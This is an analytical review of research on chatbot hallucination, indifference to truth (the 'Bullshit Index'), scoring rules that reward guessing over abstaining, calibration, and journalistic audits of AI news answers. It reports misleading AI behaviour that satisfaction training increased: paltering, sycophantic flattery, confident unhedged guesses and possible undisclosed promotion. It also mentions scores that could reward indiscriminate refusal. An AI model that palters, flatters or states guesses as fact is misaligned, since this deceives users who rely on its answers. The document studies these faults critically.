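Routledge also argues that Frankfurt's concept loses its moral force without an ulterior motive, and chatbots have none. Hicks and colleagues reply that bullshit is dangerous whatever the motive, because people who get used to it may stop caring about the difference between true and false. That could happen, but it is a prediction about readers that needs evidence, and showing that a chatbot meets a definition of bullshit doesn't establish it.

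Routledge's best argument is an analogy with a compass. A compass responds to the Earth's magnetic field, not to geographic north, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. A compass becomes misleading near the poles, where magnetic and geographic north are far apart, and a language model becomes misleading where the common sentence differs from the true one, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

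Hicks and colleagues accept that a chatbot can be right more often than chance, but they treat this as incidental. That is fair for a model that has only been pretrained. Hofweber and colleagues' argument about belief implies that it is not fair for a model that developers have also rewarded for correct answers. So the claim that every output is bullshit is wrong for these models, although they can still produce plenty of it.

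### Measuring indifference to truth

If indifference comes in degrees, researchers may be able to measure it. Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with the probability it gives to the same claim in a separate multiple-choice question. They call that probability, p, the model's internal belief. The claim, y, is 1 if the model says a statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is then

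BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements the model claims are true and false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a shop assistant model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 that four phones are waterproof. Its score depends on what it tells customers:

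| Style | Claims about the four phones | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Lying | No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Over-optimistic | Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Indifferent | Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |

The liar gets the same score as the sincere assistant because, as Frankfurt said, a liar has to keep track of the truth. The index also doesn't measure whether the beliefs are correct, so an honest mistake doesn't raise it. One weakness is that an assistant that said yes about every phone, arguably the worst bullshitter of all, would get no score, because a correlation needs variation in the claims.

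Training on customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285 in the simulated shop. Since the index can't go above 1, it must have been about 0.7 or lower before training, so the model's claims depended at least partly on its beliefs. This is evidence against the view that indifference is built into every language model, if the probabilities measure something like belief.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the assistant's replies into four categories. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without content, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are vague qualifiers, unverified claims are confident statements without evidence, and paltering is misleading people with true statements. All four became more common in the shop after the training, with paltering up by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI assistant,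 the increases were only about 8 to 10%.

Paltering also became more harmful after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each category reduced the value customers got from their purchases. The effect of paltering grew from −0.49 to −0.89, while that of unverified claims stayed at about −0.5. The most harmful category therefore consisted of true statements, which an ordinary accuracy score would count as correct.

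The categories are hard to apply, however. Liang and colleagues asked people to label replies and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The results were between 0.03 and 0.18. A language model did the main labelling. It matched the majority of the human raters 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of them agreed, so its labels are trustworthy mainly in obvious cases. Penalising weasel words may also penalise proper caution, because "may help in some cases" can be an accurate report of weak evidence.

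Asking models to reason before they answered made empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements) more common. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more honest on the MASK test when it reasoned first. Both results can be right, because lying on MASK means contradicting one's own beliefs, which a model doesn't do when it palters.

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) looked for bullshit in the wording alone. They think chatbots usually produce it, but not necessarily, because developers can connect a chatbot to a calculator or a trusted reference work. To find its typical features, they collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal *Nature*, then gave ChatGPT the titles and the journal's instructions to authors and asked it to write the articles. ChatGPT had no experiments to report, so it invented data and wrote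 vague passages that sounded scientific.

Trevisan and colleagues trained one program to tell the two sets apart by their words and another by the contexts in which words appear. Both were right 100% of the time. The researchers then applied the programs to human writing connected with George Orwell's criticism of political language and David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", and report finding the same features.

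The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because every example of bullshit came from ChatGPT and every other example came from scientists whose work *Nature* had edited. A program that had only learned to recognise ChatGPT's style would also score 100%. An early version relied on the word "fig", which appears in real articles because they have figures. The tests on human writing reduce this worry but don't remove it, because pompous language is not the same as indifference to truth. A better test would be to give ChatGPT real data to write up and check whether the bullshit score fell. Trevisan and colleagues say only that their method might serve as a measure.

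### How much should "hallucination" cover?

Some writers want to keep the word and broaden its meaning. Li and colleagues divide hallucinations into seven categories, most of which have subtypes. The right-hand column below shows what a tester would need to identify each one.

| Category | Example | What a tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Saying that Edison invented the telephone | A reference work |
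| Consistency | Answering a question instead of translating it | The user's instructions and documents, and the reply itself |
| Reference | Citing an article that doesn't exist | A search for the article |
| Sycophancy | Praising someone too much, or adopting a subservient tone | A view of how much praise is too much |
| Consensus illusion | Presenting one side of a dispute as general agreement | Evidence of what people or experts think |
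| Oversimplification | Leaving out important details | A view of which details are important |
| Prompt sensitivity | Giving a worse answer because the question has typos | The answer to the same question without typos |

The wide definition draws attention to real harms. A regulator who counts only false statements as hallucinations might ignore the reply that told the pregnant woman about the drug trials but left out the warning. Li and colleagues would classify that reply as an oversimplification.

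Under this definition, "hallucination" no longer refers to something a tester could count. A subservient tone needn't involve any false statement, and reasonable people will disagree about which details an answer should include. Categories of this kind can lead to low agreement among raters, as happened with Liang's. The list also mixes faults with their causes. Prompt sensitivity is a cause, so a reply that gave a false date because the question had typos could be counted twice. If a company announced that its hallucination rate had fallen from 10% to 5% under this definition, readers couldn't tell whether the model had become more truthful or just less flattering.

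The wide definition also makes one of Li and colleagues' conclusions too easy to reach. They argue from the taxonomy that a narrow idea of accuracy may not be enough to deal with hallucination. But this follows almost automatically once the word covers flattery and omission. The definition doesn't establish how much harm flattery and omission do, which is the more interesting question.

The first two rows of the table contain a narrower distinction, between contradicting the world and contradicting a source. OpenAI has used "hallucination" in both ways. Its GPT-4 report described hallucinations as content that is nonsensical or "untruthful in relation to certain sources". A 2025 OpenAI statement that Wyatt quotes describes them as confident answers that aren't true. Hallucination rates measured under these two definitions aren't comparable.

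A chatbot can show either fault without the other. For example, a ferry company might give its chatbot a timetable that lists the last boat at 18:40, then move that departure to 19:00.

| Reply | Agrees with the timetable? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | Yes | No |
| 19:00 | No | Yes |
| 20:00 | No | No |

The reply "18:40" is the company's fault, and the remedy is to update the timetable. Shao reports that Google's AI Overview made this kind of mistake in 2025, when it cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The reply "20:00" points to a fault in the model or in how it reads documents. The reply "19:00" is true, but the company should still worry, because a chatbot that answers without using its timetable may be wrong next time.

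Each of these faults has its own test, and two testers would usually get the same result. That is a good reason to reserve "hallucination" for plausible statements that are false or that the available sources don't support, and to specify which is meant. Sycophancy and oversimplification already have their own names. This definition would not cover the missing drug warning, since the reply was true and may have matched its source word for word. Developers need a separate test for dangerous omissions, even if everyone agrees to call them hallucinations.

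## Should a model be scored on correctness or on knowing its limits?

Most tests give a chatbot the same zero for saying "I don't know" as for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their 2025 work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still invent facts. They hold that pretraining produces the errors, and that the usual tests then give developers little reason to remove them.

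### How pretraining produces errors

The proof by Kalai and colleagues has the model judge a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and links its misjudgments to the errors it generates. The model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The judge can go wrong in two ways, and both affect what the model writes:

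- If it accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The same statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so the writing error is at least twice the judging error.
- If it rejects a true statement, the model writes that statement too rarely, and the missing probability has to go somewhere. A pretrained model usually puts about as much of its probability below the threshold as real text does. True statements can absorb little of this when errors far outnumber them, so most of it goes to false ones.

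Suppose a model knows nothing about a woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the mixture. The theorem implies an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This bound holds, because a random guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

To estimate how often a model will be this ignorant, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions, the model has to guess about 20% of the time. The facts that occur once therefore indicate how many facts the model has never seen. For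 arbitrary facts like these, the theorem is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, N is the number of examples and δ is the miscalibration. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates, no miscalibration and sr at 20%, the error rate is at least 18%, so the familiar figure of 20% is a slight simplification.

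The theorem doesn't predict errors about capital cities, which texts mention many times and models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references, since most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute these references to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain failures at counting letters in the same way. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

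Hallucination isn't inevitable on this account. A system could look up some answers in a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining doesn't produce such a system, but developers could use post-training to bring a model closer to it if they had a reason to.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, even when a model is guessing someone's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

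Developers use accuracy scores to choose their data, architectures and training methods, so guessing can spread even if nobody wants it. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Adding one more hallucination test would do little if all the others kept rewarding guesses. Waiting for perfect accuracy won't work either. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search tools, because some questions can't be answered.

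### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right should answer if its expected score is above 0:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0 an error costs nothing, which is ordinary grading. At 0.5 it costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

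Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Model A answers everything, and model B abstains on 35 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 15 |

A scores higher on plain accuracy, 70 to 60, but B scores higher at a threshold of t = 0.75, 45 to −20. If both models know the same facts, A guessed on the 35 questions that B skipped and got 10 right, a success rate of 29%. Those guesses raise A's score only if the threshold is below 29%, so B is ahead at any threshold above that.

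The right threshold depends on the use, from low for a pub quiz to very high for a drug dose. Since testers would never agree on a single value, Kalai and colleagues want them to state the threshold in each question, as some human exams state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could then guess when errors do little harm and hold back when they are serious, and the same model could be best at every threshold. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers compete on those scores.

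To see whether stating a penalty for wrong answers would change developers' incentives, researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, since it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 and GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. But when the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

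Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is crude. Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a test that specifies this is less like ordinary use. The rule also treats all errors alike, although a wrong dose is worse than a wrong middle name. It has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 18:40".

### Calibration and the Brier score

A tester can learn more by asking the model for its confidence in each answer. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

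Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. A better test is a proper scoring rule, one that gives people their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is the philosophers' quadratic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. If the real probability is p, the expected score is

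p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. Scoring the plain distance between q and y wouldn't work. Someone who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying "70%" and only 0.30 for saying "100%", so exaggeration would pay.

The three models below each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The last column applies the threshold rule as if each model answered only when its confidence was above 75%.

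| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | No | 0.30 | −20 |
| 70% every time | Yes | 0.21 | 0 |
| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 50% on the rest (25 right) | Yes | 0.17 | 30 |

All three models are equally accurate, and the last two are equally well calibrated. The third has the best Brier score because it assigns higher confidence to questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

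The two scores in the table are closely related. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold rules. To see this for the Brier score, use the version of the rule in which abstaining earns t points and an error earns 0, which creates the same incentives. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

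qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (q − y)²]

Apart from a bonus for being right, this is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. So the Brier score is a reasonable choice for testers who don't know which thresholds users will need.

### Why philosophers use these scores

Veritists need a way to value partial beliefs, because someone who is 70% sure of a statement hasn't simply got it right or wrong. Philosophers such as James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew therefore measure the value of a degree of confidence by how close it is to the truth, as the Brier score does.

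They insist on a proper score because, under the plain-distance score, a person who is 70% sure would expect to get closer to the truth by becoming certain, without learning anything new. It would be odd to count that as an improvement in the person's beliefs.

Proper scores also help explain why degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to "the drug is safe" and 0.6 to "the drug is not safe", which add up to more than 1. The sum of its squared errors is 0.45 if the drug is safe and 0.65 if it isn't. With 0.55 and 0.45, the sums would be 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the drug is safe, so the first pair is worse by a purely epistemic standard that doesn't involve bets or profits. Pluralists can accept this argument and still object that the score doesn't measure understanding.

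Current models give incoherent probabilities for a statement and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two systems whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities should have added up to 1. The average error was 0.064 for Jev, a system built to return probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. On the first-token measure, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A calibration test that uses only one form of each question wouldn't detect this.

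### When every sentence sounds equally sure

A good Brier score doesn't help readers if the model doesn't tell them how confident it is. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but every reply reads "The answer is X". People who believe every answer will be wrong 30% of the time, and nothing in the wording warns them. In another example, a model gives a 40% probability to the theory that invasions by the "Sea Peoples" caused the Bronze Age collapse and divides the rest among climate change and other causes, but tells a student without qualification that the Sea Peoples caused it.

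DeVilling blames the use of human ratings in training, because raters tend to prefer fluent, complete answers to hedged ones. As a remedy, DeVilling proposes humility in communication, which means asserting things only as firmly as the evidence allows. A humble model would make direct statements when it is more than 90% confident, add a qualification at 60 to 80%, and begin with the uncertainty below 60%. This is narrower than what virtue theorists mean by intellectual humility, since it concerns only how the model talks. DeVilling also suggests dividing the confidence a reply expresses by the evidence for it, with a ratio far above 1 meaning overconfidence, but admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

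The objection is right about probabilities that stay inside the system, but DeVilling goes too far in concluding that better calibration metrics are not the solution. Testers could ask readers how sure each reply sounds and calculate the Brier score from those ratings. The trivia model would then score 0.30 instead of 0.21, as if it had claimed certainty each time. DeVilling also prefers a weather forecaster who says "It might rain" to one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time. But a forecaster who says "60%" tells people more than one who says "might". Kalai and colleagues want tests to cover hedged language, so their proposal and DeVilling's are compatible. Neither would help much if readers ignored the hedges, which experiments on users could test.

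### Do models know what they don't know?

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the double-checking remedy, all four had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so each would have scored higher by answering no questions.

Moon found that even a high rate of abstention can be misleading. The main test covered 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt only stated the rule, and on 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. The models seemed to respond to the wording rather than the stakes.

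In another test, Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Not knowing their own chances of being right therefore can't be the only reason models fail to follow the rule. Larger models may do better. OLMo 2 32B scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75, and two other models with 14 billion parameters responded to the stated probabilities, although this barely affected how often they abstained on their own answers.

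Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions that they had little chance of answering. The questions concerned invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details that the researchers had blacked out of a document. The overall score gives a weight of 30% to holding back, which includes hedging, 45% to avoiding unqualified false answers, and 25% to calibration on the questions that the model did answer. All of these run from 0 to 1. Four of the results were:

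| Model | Holding back | Avoiding false answers | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Knowing when to abstain or hedge and being well calibrated are evidently different skills. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged the most of the 14 models, but its confidence in the answers it did give was a mediocre predictor of whether they were right. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly everything and had the second-best calibration. It also answered all 259 questions correctly in a separate test where the document contained the answer, so poor reading comprehension doesn't explain its low overall score.

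The ranking deserves some caution. The models could rarely be right, so a model that refused almost every question would score very well, and the test can't show whether a model also refuses questions it could answer. The program that sorted the replies also underestimated how often models held back, by about 14 percentage points compared with human coders, and its errors differed between Claude and the other models. The same four Claude models still ranked highest when human coders labeled a sample of the replies.

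### Incentives or architecture?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that no change in scoring can solve the problem. In this view, which is close to Mácha's, transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, learn which tokens go together but have no access to the world the tokens describe. Where the training text is sparse, a transformer gets a weak statistical signal but no sign that it lacks the facts, so it fills the gap with something that fits. The paper also treats "I don't know" as just another phrase, which the model produces when a prompt resembles those that came before it in training. Better incentives can make the phrase more common, but they can't give the model a way to recognize when to use it.

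The two sides agree that pretraining leads to errors but disagree about the cause. Kalai and colleagues have an advantage here because their proof doesn't depend on transformers. It covers any system trained to match the distribution of a large collection of text, so a different architecture with the same objective would have the same difficulty with birthdays.

Some of Moon's results do support Ackermann and Emanuilov. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which wasn't used in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Its abstention looks much more like a phrase that depends on the prompt than an assessment of its own knowledge.

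But ignorance can leave a trace inside a model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they could answer various questions and compared the replies with how they did. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a question it gets right than to one it gets wrong, with 0.5 being chance. The smallest model's AUROC was 0.52 and the largest model's was 0.82. To find where this judgment forms, the researchers scrambled the subject of a question and then restored the network's internal states one layer at a time. The judgment recovered most strongly about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research had found factual associations about a third of the way through, so the judgment seems to involve more than recalling a fact.

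This signal is imperfect, and training can damage it. When Fu and colleagues taught the models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at predicting which ones. Further training on this prediction then raised all seven above their starting level. According to Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were also well calibrated after pretraining but became less so during reinforcement learning. Both findings fit the incentive account better because they suggest that models have some information about their limits and that training determines whether they use it.

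The differences that Şenol and colleagues found support the same conclusion. On questions about invented people and things, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Architecture alone can't explain such a gap, since the models are presumably all transformers. In 95.8% of matched pairs of documents, models held back when a detail was blacked out and gave it correctly when the researchers restored it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a visible "[REDACTED]" marked each gap, and a model could have learned to respond to the mark.

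Ackermann and Emanuilov's own evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that compares each of a model's answers with a database and blocks any that the database doesn't support. No false answers got through in tests on American rivers and on philosophers. The design is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can't track truth, because a filter that holds the right answers would stop false ones from any source, including a person. It also doesn't show that only an external check can work. In a 50-question test of older models in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain was enough to eliminate hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though both then abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered.

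Formally checked proofs are harder to reconcile with the claim that transformers only produce what sounds right. Proof checkers guarantee that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but they didn't write it. A system that couldn't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones at all almost certainly could not have produced 17 million lines that pass. Ackermann and Emanuilov could fairly reply that the guarantee still comes from outside the model, and that most questions have no proof checker.

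For those questions, developers can combine the two approaches. The model estimates its chance of being right, and a separate program applies the threshold. Moon tried this by asking each small model whether its answer was correct, adjusting that probability to fit the model's past accuracy, and releasing the answer only if the probability exceeded t. At a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models had to answer everything, they got 35 to 61% right. The adjustment didn't always work on new material. After Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with more obscure subjects, the system scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had never answered.

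## How can accurate answers mislead people or narrow debate?

A language model that answered only when it was right could still mislead people. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of AI answers about the news, includes an example from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Most readers would take that to mean about one event in nine. But ChatGPT's source had recorded 219 disasters and had enough information to study only 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The word "analysed" was a mistake, but if ChatGPT had written "recorded" instead, the answer would have been accurate and readers would have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

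### True statements, false impressions

People usually assume that a helpful answer includes whatever matters most, so they draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose ten studies have tested a food supplement, each with a 60% chance of getting the right result, and five found that it works while five found that it doesn't. Someone who started out undecided and heard about all ten should still be 50% confident that it works. If a chatbot reports only the five favourable studies and the person assumes they are all the evidence, the odds that it works seem to be (0.6/0.4)⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the person becomes 88% confident. If the supplement doesn't work, their score on the philosophers' quadratic measure of accuracy has fallen from −0.25 to −0.78, although everything the chatbot told them was true.

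As with the missing drug warning, one more sentence saying that five other studies found no effect would have prevented this. A test that checks each sentence separately would still rate the answer as fully accurate.

The table shows six ways this can happen. The three news examples come from the EBU. The sushi example comes from Li and colleagues, who count several of these faults as hallucinations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the sycophantic reply as an illustration. The drug trial example is invented.

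| Fault | Example | What the reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selective emphasis | ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster that Donald Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told a Belgian one that it mainly targeted the European Union | The other targets |
| Omitted caveat | Perplexity gave 10,000 to 100,000 deaths as an unconfirmed figure for an earthquake in Myanmar | The figure was an early estimate from a forecasting model |
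| False consensus | Copilot drew on a radio debate about China's exports but gave only one side | The other side |
| Oversimplification | "The drug relieves back pain", based on a trial with young athletes | Who took part in the trial |
| Undisclosed promotion | A user discussing sushi reported that ChatGPT suggested a nutrition programme, with a link | Whether anybody had paid for the suggestion |
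| Sycophancy | "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." | How the other person saw the quarrel |

Promotion is the hardest of these to detect from the answer alone, because an honest recommendation could contain the same correct product name, price and link. An OpenAI engineer attributed reports like the one about sushi to hallucination, but Li and colleagues reply that outsiders can't easily rule out a commercial motive. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that some tools recommended dubious premium services although free ones were available. That doesn't show that anyone had paid for the recommendations, but users could have lost money either way.

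Oversimplification is easier to measure when the original is available for comparison. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original's, as when a summary turns "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of finding a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in ones written by people. The models tested are now old. Whether an overgeneralisation is misleading or false depends on how strictly people read it, since "the treatment helps patients" is true if it means some patients but false if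 it means patients in general.

### Audits that score more than correctness

The EBU and the BBC studied AI answers to news questions with journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 the journalists put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. They then judged 2,709 answers on five criteria, including sourcing, context and editorialising. For sourcing, they checked whether the cited source supported the claim. For context, they checked whether a non-expert would get enough information and viewpoints to understand the issue. For editorialising, they checked whether the answer added a value judgment that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.

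| Criterion | Answers with a significant problem | Lowest and highest figures among broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% and 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 2% and 15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% and 67% |

Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The other problems were therefore the only significant ones in about 25% of the answers, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed more than half of the faulty answers. Much of the gap between the 45% and the 20% is due to Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two assistants.

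Missing context can immediately leave a reader with a false belief, while a broken source link on a true claim does no harm until the reader needs to check it. Copilot had the most trouble with context, with significant problems in 23% of its answers, compared with roughly 10% for the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers. Short answers aren't necessarily accurate, either. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about public services and reports that models given examples to follow said less and also became less accurate.

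The rate of problems depended heavily on the kind of question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants would look much better on a benchmark of questions like the World Cup one.

The figures should be treated with some caution because the judges worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and those organisations have an interest in showing that chatbots handle it badly. Some broadcasters may also have marked more strictly than others, which could explain part of the range from 26% to 67%. The assistants were already improving, too. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round. The EBU was still citing the 2025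 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news.

Newer systems do much better on correctness alone. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from BBC stories over 14 days in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. The top systems lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Models that scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19 and 70% when a question contained a subtly false detail, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. So a user who misremembers a story can get a much worse answer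 than the headline score suggests. Because the questions asked for single facts, such as a date or a city, the test can't show whether chatbots have also become better at providing context.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its benchmark to cover more than single facts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of the series, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, some of them simple and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria are:

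- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and what is opinion
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency from day to day and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. Such an answer would have been correct for an English reader but might have cost a Scottish reader money. Repeating the questions daily can also show that a model is right on Monday and wrong on Sunday, which a single test can't. The model's average score doesn't reflect the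 fact that a person who asks on Sunday gets only the wrong answer.

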